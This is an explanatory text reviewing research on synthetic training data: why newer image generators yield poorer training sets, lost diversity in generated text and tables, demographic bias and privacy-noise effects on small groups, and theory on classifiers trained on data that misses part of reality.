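*When Pretty Isn't Useful* found that as the visual quality of image models improved, their images became worse training data. With each of thirteen generators, the researchers produced 500 images in each of 200 categories, using little more than the category's name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each generator's images. For five of the generators, they also trained models for object detection and for segmentation (outlining objects in a picture). The table shows those five. A segmentation score of 100 would mean that the predicted outlines overlapped perfectly with the reference outlines.

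| Training images | Released | Classification accuracy on real photographs | Classification accuracy on new images from the same generator | Segmentation score on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 73.0% | | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% | 40.2 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% | 27.9 |
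| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% | 12.6 |

The oldest generator gave the best results and the newest gave the worst. Detection scores also fell, from 11.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.1 for Qwen-Image, compared with 20.2 for real photographs. But the decline was uneven, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 giving an accuracy of 30.5%, well below the later version 3.0. Distillation also explains some of the worst results, since three of the four lowest classification scores came from distilled generators.

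The newer generators followed prompts better. Of the thirteen generators, those that scored higher on prompt-following benchmarks tended to produce less useful training data when the prompt was only a category name. A generator that follows prompts closely may add few details that the prompt does not mention, such as an unusual setting or a partly hidden object.

The second column of accuracy figures shows that the classifiers' low accuracy on real photographs was not due to a failure to learn. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures but only 9.9% of real photographs. It had learned to separate the categories as they appear in its training pictures, which was easy because the pictures within each category were so alike.

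### What the generated pictures lack

To find out which features were responsible, the researchers trained classifiers on altered versions of the images. To test shape alone, they converted every picture into a depth map, which records how far away each point is and omits colour and texture. To test texture alone, they used a classifier limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain a shape. They also repeated the test with coarse patterns and fine detail. In each case, they compared training on synthetic images with training on real images altered in the same way.

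The gap between synthetic and real training was smaller for depth maps than for ordinary pictures, and larger for texture. Coarse patterns transferred better to real photographs than fine detail did. The generators therefore reproduce the shapes and layout of objects fairly well, but surfaces such as fur or fabric differ from real ones. The autoencoder experiment shows that compression alone causes part of this loss.

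The researchers also computed density and coverage from 100,000 images. Classifiers did better on real photographs when the training set had lower density and higher coverage. Many of the generators with poor results had high density, meaning their pictures crowded into a small part of the real range. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low density as well as low coverage, because their pictures lay outside the range of real photographs.

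Classifiers trained on real photographs also did far better on synthetic pictures than classifiers trained on synthetic pictures did on real photographs. A generator that produced recognisable images with little variation, such as the same perfect 7 every time, would give the same result.

### How much depends on settings and prompts

The study used only publicly available generators, so it does not show how proprietary ones would perform. It also used the same low guidance weight, 2.0, for most comparisons, although the best weight varies between generators. When Bartkowiak and colleagues used the best weight they had tried for each generator, the differences between generations shrank. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2-klein and Z-Image all reached about 45%, while SDXL and FLUX.1-dev stayed near 31%. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest generator in the test, still had the highest score,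 at 52.1%. Guidance therefore seems to explain part of the decline in newer generators, but not all of it.

Detailed prompts recover more variation than category names do. *When Pretty* used prompts written by GPT-4.1-nano, which described the foreground, background and visible objects of each real training photograph in two or three sentences. Coverage rose and density fell, especially for generators that had done badly with category names. Classifiers became better at recognising real photographs but barely improved on texture and fine detail, so rewriting a prompt can change what is in a picture without making its surfaces more realistic.

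These captions are a best case because each synthetic picture requires a real photograph, and people who already have real photographs have less need for synthetic ones. The number of different captions also matters. The newer generators lost more of their advantage from captions than the older ones did when each category had 100 captions with five pictures generated from each, instead of 500 captions with one picture each.

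Varied prompts can make up for a generator's lack of variety, but how well this works depends on the generator. A language model can write such prompts without seeing any photographs. With simple prompts, Bartkowiak and colleagues' corrected version of FLUX.2-klein beat the released version by 26.9 points, but with prompts from a language model the gap was only 2.1 points. For SD-Turbo, the correction still added 16.7 points with the language model's prompts.

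### Smoothed tables

Oversmoothing is harder to see in a table than in pictures. In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026) looked for it by measuring how densely real records surround each record. Using the numerical columns, they found the 20 real records closest to each record and divided 1 by the average distance to them. The result is high for a patient with common measurements and low for an unusual one.

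The variance of these values shows whether a dataset has both crowded and sparse regions, as real data usually does. The researchers compared three real datasets with synthetic versions generated by CTGAN (a GAN adapted to tables) and TVAE (which uses an autoencoder).

| Dataset | Variance in real data | Variance in CTGAN data | Variance in TVAE data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular patients | 30.7 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
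| Credit card clients | 7.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Census income records | 27.4 | 18.0 | 18.6 |

For the cardiovascular patients, both generators cut the variance in crowding to about a fifth, while the average fell much less, from 7.6 to about 6.2. The synthetic data therefore had fewer tight clusters and fewer isolated cases. For the census records, the variance fell by only about a third, so the amount of smoothing depends heavily on the dataset.

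### Lost diversity in text

Sampling settings in language models can have a similar effect to the guidance weight used for images. A temperature of 0.7 raises the probability of each candidate word to the power of 1/0.7 and rescales the results. If one word is five times as probable as another, the model then chooses it about ten times as often. A top-p setting of 0.9 keeps only the most probable words that together account for 90% of the probability. Both settings are meant to reduce unusual wording, because many mistakes also occur there.

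In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) ran twelve language models with these two settings on questions from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers. They scored how little the wording of each answer overlapped with the others, on a scale where 100 means no overlap. The human answers scored 89 and the generated ones about 80. Vocabulary also grew more slowly in the generated text, so each additional page contained fewer new words. The scores for meaning differed little, at 0.95 for the models and 0.97 for people on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because answers to the same factual question have to say similar things.

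Larger models did not produce more diverse answers than smaller ones. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that training models to follow instructions may give their answers a common structure regardless of model size, but they did not test this. The generated answers were about three times as long as the human ones, which makes the comparison of wording less exact.

A clearer sign of narrowing is how predictable the text is. Perplexity measures this as the effective number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers from other models of similar size and 7.0 on human answers. Answers from unrelated models were much closer to what Llama would have written than human answers were.

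Mixing several generators appears to restore only some of the lost variety. Schaffelder and Gatt trained copies of Llama on different sets of answers, then measured how predictable the copies' new answers were to the original model.

| Answers used for training | Mean perplexity of the new answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 |
| Generated by Llama alone | 1.26 |
| Generated by four models | 1.38 |
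| Written by people | 2.68 |

Training Llama on its own answers made its output slightly less varied, and repeating the process can reduce variation further. Training it on answers from four models made its output slightly more varied. The four-model mix also made Llama better at predicting human text, while training on its own answers made it worse at this.

Language models also lose variation when they simulate people's opinions. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, wanted to train a model to imitate Reddit users. One real post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. A language model given a basic prompt wrote a balanced answer. With a more careful prompt it took a side, but it gave much the same reasons across many attempts. Real users also mocked the person who posted, expressed quite different emotions or analysed how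 Reddit's voting system distorts what people see. Another language model assigned the generated replies a narrow range of high probabilities and the real replies a much wider, lower range.

Wu and Khatua then trained one simulator on 10,000 generated replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same method and amount of computing. The training reward measured how closely the simulator's reply matched the one in the dataset. It rose steadily on the generated replies but barely moved on the real ones. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the method worked. Wu and Khatua suggest a wider range of prompts might improve the synthetic data, but they chose to collect real replies instead.

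### When smoothing helps

Some variation in real data is noise, and removing it can make a pattern easier to learn. In the blood pressure example, each real value is the conditional mean plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 11.6. If a student model only has to predict average blood pressure from the predictors, the conditional means are better labels than the real values, provided the model that produced them was accurate. The student can learn the same relationship from fewer records because the random part is gone. But if the student has to estimate how many patients are at least 30 points above the mean, the same labels make such patients appear almost thirty times too rare.

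Yavo and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier to predict heart disease, using real or synthetic versions of the cardiovascular data, the most heavily smoothed of their three datasets. They then tested the classifiers on real patients. Five of the simpler kinds, including logistic regression, did better when trained on synthetic data than on real data. Some linear models gained 5 to 8 points on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Classifiers based on decision trees did worse. The AUC of XGBoost, a widely used one, fell from 0.80 to about 0.77.

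Yavo and colleagues interpret the gains as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A linear model draws a single boundary through all the patients, so a few odd records can shift it, and smoothing reduces their influence. Decision trees divide patients into many small groups and can use the local differences that smoothing removes. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. They also warn that the synthetic data may underrepresent patients with extreme measurements, which would be hidden behind a better average score because typical patients make up most of the test set.

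## Missing groups and wrong proportions

Distribution bias means that some groups or cases are missing from the data or appear in the wrong proportions. It is easy to overlook because each record can look normal. It often becomes apparent only when a model trained on the data works worse for some people than for others.

### Imbalance inherited from the source

If a group is underrepresented in the source data, a generator that reproduces the data accurately will underrepresent it too. Cofone and colleagues discuss a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past applicants' CVs, most of them from men. The tool rated men higher and penalised CVs that showed the applicant was a woman. Adding synthetic CVs with the same statistics would not have helped, because they would have had the same shortage of women.

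Face collections have similar gaps. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) labelled the age, race and gender of people in four widely used image datasets and scored how far each dataset was from an equal split. A score of 0 means perfect balance, and a 90:10 split between two groups scores 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The four datasets scored between 0.45 and 0.58. The researchers then used a generic prompt to generate 1,000 faces with Flux.2, a recent text-to-image model, and these scored 0.89. They did not measure Flux.2's training data, so it is unclear how much of the imbalance came from that data and how much the model added.

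### Categories that disappear

Some groups are missing from the data used to train the generator. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 people, and a generator trained on a sample without the group has no information about it.

A generator can also omit a category that its training data contains. A GAN's generator incurs little penalty for never producing a rare category, as long as the discriminator classifies its other records as real. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, trained a GAN called PATE-GAN on handwritten digits after removing about 90% of the 8s, and it produced no 8s. When they kept a quarter of the 8s, classifiers trained on the generated digits did especially badly on 2, 5 and 9. The researchers suggest that this is because those digits resemble an 8. If so, a shortage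 in one category can also harm similar ones.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing how the generator trains. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes the method used in CTGAN, which generates tabular data. During training, CTGAN repeatedly picks a category and learns to produce records that belong to it, so it trains on rare categories more often than it would if it sampled them in proportion to their share of the data.

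### How sharpened sampling shrinks a group

Even a generator that has learned the right proportions can produce the wrong ones if the developer sharpens its sampling. Suppose a language model is writing patient descriptions and chooses between two groups, one with a probability of 10% and the other with 90%. At a temperature of 0.7, the smaller group's share becomes

$$\text{new share} = \frac{0.1^{1/0.7}}{0.1^{1/0.7} + 0.9^{1/0.7}} = \frac{0.0373}{0.0373 + 0.8603} \approx 4.2\%$$

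The smaller the group, the larger the proportion it loses:

| Original share | Share at temperature 0.7 | Proportion of the group lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 30% | 23.0% | about a quarter |
| 10% | 4.2% | more than half |
| 1% | 0.14% | about six sevenths |

A top-p setting of 0.9 would remove the 10% group entirely, because the other option alone accounts for 90% of the probability.

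The effect of temperature on a group's share depends on how the probability is distributed. If ten groups each have a 10% share, temperature doesn't change their shares. But if a group's 10% is divided among ten words at 1% each, while the majority has a single word at 90%, the group's total share falls to about 1.6%. A minority that the model describes in many different ways can therefore shrink more than one it always describes in the same way.

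### Stereotyped portrayals

A group can make up the right share of a dataset and still appear in the wrong roles. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited eight face generators and found that the age, gender and race of the faces shifted with the emotion in the prompt. The program that labeled the faces was 97% accurate for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age, and the researchers found no pattern in its errors that could explain the shifts. An emotion classifier trained on such faces could learn to use age or gender as a clue to someone's mood.

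Synthetic tables can also contain stereotypes. Ganev and colleagues adjusted a census dataset so that high incomes were equally common among men and women. Trained on this dataset under strong privacy settings, PATE-GAN introduced a link between sex and income in the records it generated.

A text generator may attribute the wrong opinions to a group. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to questions about values with survey answers from people in four cultures. The models' answers were closer to those of Portuguese and Spanish respondents than to those of Arabic and Chinese respondents.

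Researchers who build text generators seldom examine such differences closely. In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues reviewed 52 conference papers on generating synthetic text. Twenty-five used the word "diverse" or "diversity", but only eight directly addressed problems affecting non-dominant groups. Only one started from the needs of particular users, online shoppers with limited English who often misspelled their searches.

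Naming each demographic group in the prompts does more to even out group sizes than to make the faces more varied. When Karpukhin and colleagues cycled through demographic descriptions in their Flux.2 prompts, the imbalance score fell from 0.89 to 0.10, meaning the groups were closer to equal in size. However, the average difference between each face and its closest match in the set also fell, from 0.26 to 0.20, meaning the faces looked more alike.

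### Why privacy noise harms small groups more

Hospitals and statistical offices that release synthetic data often use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the output. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A private algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ must satisfy

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D_2) \in S]$$

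for every set $S$ of possible outputs. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one more person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

One way to meet this limit is to add random noise to counts. The noise has to be large enough to hide one person, so its size is the same for a group of 20 as for a group of 10,000. With ε = 0.1, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which is 0.14% of the larger group but about 70% of the smaller one.

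Noise can also change the proportions. PrivBayes, a generator built from noisy counts, replaces negative counts with zero. This removes the downward errors on empty categories but keeps the upward ones, so in this example an empty category would get an average count of 5. Large categories hardly change, so the groups become closer in size.

Other methods shift the proportions the opposite way. PATE-GAN divides the real records among several discriminators, which vote on whether a generated record looks real, and adds noise to the votes. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the discriminators learn to recognise the largest groups best because they train mostly on members of those groups.

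The researchers tested PrivBayes, PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN on census and hospital records at several levels of privacy. At each level, they trained ten generators and drew ten datasets from each. As privacy became stronger, PrivBayes generally reduced the gap in size between groups, which they called a "Robin Hood" effect. PATE-GAN generally widened it, a "Matthew" effect, after the biblical saying that those who have will receive more. When women made up less than 10% of the census records, PATE-GAN produced almost no records of women at most privacy levels. DP-WGAN gave mixed results.

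Ganev and colleagues then trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real people's records. Accuracy generally fell more or varied more for the smaller group, whether its share of the data had grown or shrunk. A group could still lose accuracy when the groups were equal in size, probably because noise had distorted the content of its records as well as their number.

Removing the noise also puts small groups at risk. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reports that generators are more likely to overfit under-represented groups, and that privacy attacks succeed more often where this happens. People in these groups are therefore among those who most need the noise's protection, even though it harms their data the most.

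### Newer private generators

The GANs in that study are no longer the best private generators for tables. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) cites several benchmarks in which methods based on marginals outperformed them. A marginal is a table of counts for a few columns, such as age group by diagnosis. These methods add noise to selected marginals and then construct records that match the noisy counts. AIM and MST are two leading examples.

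*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) examined both methods and found a less regular pattern than the 2021 study had. Privacy noise had no visible effect on MST, apparently because its simple model already caused larger errors than the noise did. AIM treated groups more unequally under weak privacy (ε = 10 and ε = 100) than under strong privacy or none, because one of its features made it stop at those weak settings before it had learned enough about the data.

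In the same study, fitting a separate model to each group generally reduced the disparities. Under strong privacy protection, though, the separate models produced less useful data and put the minority at a disadvantage when the groups differed in size. A small group's model has fewer records to outweigh the noise.

### Group errors after training on generated text

Li and colleagues tested how generated biographies affect a model's treatment of men and women. They trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 3,600 biographies from six professions. The model had written between 0 and 50% of these itself, and the rest were real. Six of the prompts for generating biographies deliberately introduced bias, for example by contrasting men with women or by implying gender through a name, and a seventh was neutral. They then asked the model to identify the professions of 1,800 real people, half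 of them women.

Adding generated biographies raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women, whichever type of bias the prompts introduced. The model also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men. With the neutral prompt, Llama generated more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including software engineering, so a shortage of women in the generated text does not explain these differences.

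A larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result. When the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones, the model recommended lower salaries for men, higher salaries for women, and hiring a smaller proportion of men. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI had already trained the model to be fair and inclusive, but they did not test that explanation. Developers therefore cannot assume that a bias found in one model will run in the same direction in another.

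Three remedies were tested: labelling generated text as possibly biased, hiding words that identified a group, and training the model to represent real and generated text more similarly. None worked well on every task. Hiding words, for instance, worked best when only 5% of the data was generated.

### Group errors after training on generated faces

*Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) compared face recognition models trained on six synthetic datasets and one real one, CASIA-WebFace. The test, called BA-test, has 3,600 photographs divided equally among eight groups, with similar lighting, image quality and head positions. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it wrongly matched 10% of pairs showing different people, then measured how often it correctly matched pairs showing the same person.

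| Training data | Lowest group | Highest group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiFace | 57.3% | 69.7% | 12.3 |
| SFace | 69.3% | 78.3% | 9.0 |
| IDiff-Face | 82.7% | 91.8% | 9.1 |
| DCFace | 93.1% | 98.3% | 5.2 |
| HSFace10K | 85.1% | 96.2% | 11.1 |
| VFace10K | 82.2% | 94.9% | 12.7 |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1.0 |

The model trained on VFace10K averaged 93.9% on five standard tests, only 0.9 points below the model trained on real photographs. But that average would not have revealed that the VFace10K model failed to match almost 18% of the pairs showing Asian women on BA-test.

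The real dataset's gap may look small partly because its scores are close to 100%. On BFW, a harder test of the same eight groups, its gap was 5.1 points, still below the synthetic datasets' 8.2 to 21.2. Much of the difference arises because synthetic training raised the overall error rate, with worse results for every group. The VFace10K model missed 1.6 times as many BFW pairs in its worst group as in its best, a lower ratio than the 1.9 for the model trained on real photographs.

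### Generating more of an under-represented group

A developer can generate more records for the groups that the real data lacks. In the notation of Abdel-Azim and colleagues, the generator samples from $\hat{P}(\cdot \mid A = a)$, its estimate of the data for people whose attribute $A$ is $a$, instead of from the whole population. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* applied this to intensive-care records and reported that it made the synthetic patient groups fairer without lowering the quality of the data.

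For SynthFaces, Karpukhin and colleagues trained a model on about 50,000 real faces, represented as lists of numbers, and used it to generate new identities with chosen ages, races and genders. An image generator then drew the faces. In a sample of 1,000, the imbalance score was about 0.04, compared with 0.10 for Flux.2 with balanced prompts, and the faces varied much more than Flux.2's.

Later processing can undo some of this balance. Removing flawed images and faces that were too similar raised the imbalance score for age from 0.0001 to 0.12. The similar faces were mostly in combinations of age and race that had been rare in the real training data. The developer had set equal quotas, but the generator still produced less varied faces for some groups than for others.

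To measure fairness, the team trained a recognition model on 500,000 of these faces. They set it to match different people wrongly in 0.1% of cases and calculated, for each racial group,

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group's true matches missed}}{\text{share of all true matches missed}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the group fares the same as everyone else. Averaged over five tests, the worst group's ratio was 1.10 for SynthFaces, compared with 1.28 and 1.53 for models trained on two other synthetic datasets, HyperFace and Vec2Face. But the SynthFaces model was less accurate overall, and a high error rate can make the ratio look better. A model that misses 55% of a group's matches and 50% of matches overall has a ratio of 1.1, while one that misses 2% and 1% has a ratio of 2. The Vec2Face model also used a different neural network, so the balance of the data may not explain the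 whole difference.

### Medical images

The best-known evidence that targeted generation can improve fairness comes from medicine. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained separate diffusion models for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They used each model to generate images of specified diagnoses, in some cases also specifying the patient's sex or another attribute. When they specified an attribute, they generated equal numbers of images for each of its values but kept each disease as common as in the original data. They then trained a diagnostic classifier on the real and synthetic images together.

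The table shows results on data from places that supplied no labelled training images. The exception is the fairness result for tissue slides, which compares the training hospitals. Percentages are relative to a classifier trained without the synthetic images.

| Images | Unlabelled images used to train the generator | Diagnostic performance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 1.8 million from the training hospitals | Accuracy up 48.5% | Gap between hospitals down 20 points |
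| Chest X-rays | None from the outside test population | Average AUC up 5.2% | Gap between sexes down 44.6% |
| Skin photographs | Images from both outside test populations | Detection of high-risk conditions up 63.5% | Gap between sexes 7.5 times smaller |

Much of the gain on tissue slides came from a simpler technique, randomly changing the images' colours, which helps because hospitals stain tissue differently. The best classifier combined this with synthetic images, but was only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour changes alone.

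In the skin experiment, the generator learned from labelled photographs from the United States and from unlabelled photographs of the Australian and Colombian populations on which the researchers later tested the classifier. A clinic that wanted similar results would therefore need pictures from its own patients, although it would not have to pay doctors to label them. The X-ray experiment is better evidence that the method can work without images from the new population. The skin figures in the table are for the Australian test, with at most 100 training images from the under-represented sex. That sex was over-represented in the Australian photographs, so improving its results also raised the overall score.

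Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may be unable to produce images of some combinations of disease and patient group, or may produce inaccurate ones, which would train the classifier to make confident mistakes. They recommend using synthetic images in addition to collecting more real data from under-represented patients.

### Later tests of targeted generation

Two later studies of chest images support the idea that synthetic data can help disadvantaged groups, although neither repeated the original experiments exactly. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic X-rays before real ones, and performance improved for every demographic group in every dataset. Classifiers trained on synthetic images alone had the smallest differences between groups in how often they missed a disease.

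*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) trained a classifier on a balanced set of synthetic chest CT scans, then on only 1% of the real scans. This classifier did better than one trained on all the real scans, both on average and for the worst-served group. A comparison of training schedules on the same data showed that the improvement came from training on synthetic images first, rather than from the mix of patients. This weakens the argument that such data is useful because its groups are balanced.

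Better average accuracy does not always reduce the differences between groups. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) used synthetic low-resolution images to improve the average accuracy of face recognition, but found no consistent reduction in demographic disparity. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reduced group differences by preventing diagnostic models from using demographic clues, but the improvement did not transfer to data from other settings. Although that study did not use synthetic data, a classifier trained on balanced synthetic images could have the same problem, so a hospital would need to measure errors for each group among its own patients.

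## What a model can learn from data that misses part of reality

A classifier can score well on synthetic test data and still fail on real cases that the data leaves out. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) sets out the conditions under which a developer can rule this out mathematically. The theory covers classifiers that choose between two labels. It assumes that a synthetic record is as likely to have each label as a real record with the same features, so the synthetic data can be wrong only in which records appear and how often, not in their labels.

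### When the synthetic data covers everything

In the best case, the generator can produce every kind of record that occurs in the world. The density ratio of a kind of record is its frequency in the real data (P) divided by its frequency in the synthetic data (Q). If snow scenes are a tenth as common in synthetic street photographs as in real ones, their ratio is 10.

Let $C$ be the largest density ratio for any kind of record, and let $g(x)$ measure how far the model's predicted label probabilities are from the true ones for record $x$. The average over real records is then

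$$E_P[g(x)] = E_Q\!\left[g(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] \le C\,E_Q[g(x)]$$

A model that predicts well on synthetic records must therefore also do fairly well on real ones. From this, Odunlami and colleagues derive a limit on the excess error, which is how far a classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Apart from constants, the limit is

$$\text{excess error} \lesssim \sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\mathcal F} + r_n)}, \qquad r_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

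Here $n$ is the number of synthetic records, and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is the error that remains with unlimited data because the chosen type of model cannot represent the truth exactly. When $C$ is 1, this is the ordinary limit for training on real data. When $C$ is 10, the limit is about 3.2 times higher, and reducing $C r_n$ to its value at $C = 1$ takes 100 times as many records. These are worst-case limits, so actual training may need far fewer records.

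To test this case, the researchers placed real points in a ring and synthetic points across a disc containing the ring. They trained small neural networks on each set 100 times. Both kinds of training improved at a similar rate, but results from synthetic training varied much more when the sample was small, because few synthetic points might land in the ring. The researchers recommend generating many more synthetic records than the number of real records one would collect.

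Nobody can confirm that a generator of realistic images meets the condition. A GAN turns a short list of random numbers into an image with far more values, so it can probably produce only a small fraction of possible images. Diffusion models may give every image some probability, but Odunlami and colleagues consider this uncertain.

### When part of reality is missing

If a generator never produces snow scenes, a classifier that gives the wrong answer on them can look as good as the best possible one. For example, a classifier that gives the opposite answer to the best one on every snow scene, and the same answer on everything else, has the same error on synthetic data. Neither a larger synthetic training set nor a synthetic test set would reveal the difference.

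Let $M$ be the missing region, $h^\star$ the best classifier and $\varepsilon$ any small number. If the model type is flexible enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the second classifier, it includes some classifier $h$ with

$$\text{err}_Q(h) \le \text{err}_Q(h^\star) + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{err}_M(h) \ge \text{worst possible err}_M - \varepsilon$$

where $\text{err}_M$ is the share of all real records that lie in $M$ and get the wrong label. If snow scenes make up 2% of real photographs, this failure adds at most 2 points to the overall error, although the classifier is wrong about nearly every snow scene. If Q misses all of P, the overall error can approach 100%.

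The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but training may never produce it. A model's behavior on snow scenes it has never seen depends on its architecture, starting weights and training algorithm.

The effect also depends on which part is missing. Odunlami and colleagues started with identical real and synthetic distributions and gradually moved the synthetic points away. When they moved the points across the boundary between the two classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the error rose steeply to the level of guessing. At one point during this shift, the best training runs were still as accurate as possible while the worst were no better than chance. When they moved the points along the boundary instead, both classes remained in the data, and the median run did much better than guessing even after the real and synthetic points had stopped overlapping, though results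 still varied widely.

### Why a small distance is not enough

Researchers often measure the gap between P and Q by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that synthetic records would have to move to turn Q into P. Two distributions can be close by this measure without overlapping.

For example, suppose real sensor readings are always an even number of hundredths (0.00, 0.02, ..., 0.98) and synthetic readings are always an odd number (0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99). Moving each synthetic reading by 0.01 turns one set into the other, so the distance between them is 0.01. But the sets share no values, so a classifier could use the last digit to be right on every synthetic reading and wrong on every real one. The same could happen if the readings were even and odd numbers of thousandths, where the distance would be only 0.001.

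An ordinary model is unlikely to behave so strangely, but ruling this out requires an assumption about the model as well as the data.

### What smoothness restores

The assumption that Odunlami and colleagues add is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly a function can change. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score, with positive values meaning one label and negative values the other. Let $f^\star(x)$ be the corresponding true score, and let the two functions have constants $L_f$ and $L^\star$. Around each synthetic record that the model classifies correctly, draw a ball of radius

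$$r(x) = \min\left(\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\; \frac{|f^\star(x)|}{L^\star}\right)$$

Neither score can change sign inside this ball. If the model's score is 2 and its constant is 4, the score cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.5. If the true score is 3 and its constant is 10, the true label cannot change within 0.3. The model therefore gives the correct label to any real record less than 0.3 away. The excess error is at most the share of real records outside all the balls, so if 96% of real records lie inside at least one ball, the excess error is at most 4 percentage points. This bound holds even when P and Q have no record in common.

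The balls shrink towards the boundary between classes, where both scores approach zero. To calculate the limit, a developer would need the true score, which is unavailable for photographs or patients, and real records to count how many fall outside. The result explains why nearby synthetic data is usually useful, but developers cannot use it to certify a dataset without real data.

Under a similar smoothness condition, a small Wasserstein distance $W_1$ does limit the error. The quantity under the square root becomes $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F} + r_n + L\,W_1$, where $L$ combines the smoothness of the model and of the true labels. This limit is very loose. With $L = 5$ and $W_1 = 0.01$, the distance term alone allows an excess error of about 32 points. Making the model smoother reduces $L$ but makes the truth harder to fit. The researchers therefore prefer the limit based on balls.

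Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, used smoothness to study mixtures of real and synthetic data. Adding synthetic data makes the trained model less sensitive to any single real record, but it also pulls the model towards the synthetic distribution. Their upper bound on the error is therefore lowest at some intermediate share of synthetic data. If the real and synthetic distributions were identical, it would be best to generate as much data as possible.

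### Recreating eight kinds of animal

To compare modern image generators with the theory, Odunlami and colleagues used four of them to recreate ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described each of the 10,400 photographs, and the descriptions served as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set. HunyuanImage 3.0, which needed much more computing power, made only 1,000 images. The four models produced 32,200 images in total.

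The researchers then trained a classifier to tell real photographs from generated ones. In theory, a classifier can do this perfectly if and only if P and Q do not overlap. The classifier was almost perfect for all four generators, even though many of the generated images looked like photographs to people.

The researchers also deliberately built the kind of classifier the theory describes, by training a model on synthetic images with correct labels and real photographs with reversed labels. The model misclassified up to 0.5% of synthetic images and 99.25% of real ones. A developer with only synthetic test images would have rated it excellent. The researchers say ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a model.

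A network that can distinguish real images from synthetic images can identify the animal and then reverse its answer whenever the image is real. The deliberately built classifier therefore adds little independent evidence about how much of reality the generators miss.

### What the real-or-synthetic test detects

The test may also detect differences that have nothing to do with bears. ImageNet photographs are compressed JPEG files, and Odunlami and colleagues do not report giving the real and synthetic images the same file format or compression. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied detectors trained on GenImage, a collection in which the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones are uncompressed. They found that one detector had partly learned to recognise JPEG files. It classified 80.5% of uncompressed photographs of faces as real, 94.8% of the same photographs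 after light compression, and all of them after heavier compression.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes the same danger in a dataset where the real images were WebP files and the synthetic ones were JPEGs. Saving every image in the same way partly solves the problem, but it can hide genuine differences. *CO-SPY* (2025) compared 500 real and 500 synthetic images and found unusual fine patterns in the synthetic ones. JPEG compression greatly reduced these patterns.

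A difference in compression between real and generated images is enough for the theorem to apply, because a classifier could use it to decide when to reverse its answer. The kind of difference still matters to a developer, since re-saving the files can remove a difference in compression but can't add a missing pose or habitat. Detection could be near-perfect because of compression alone, so it doesn't show that the generated images lack important content.

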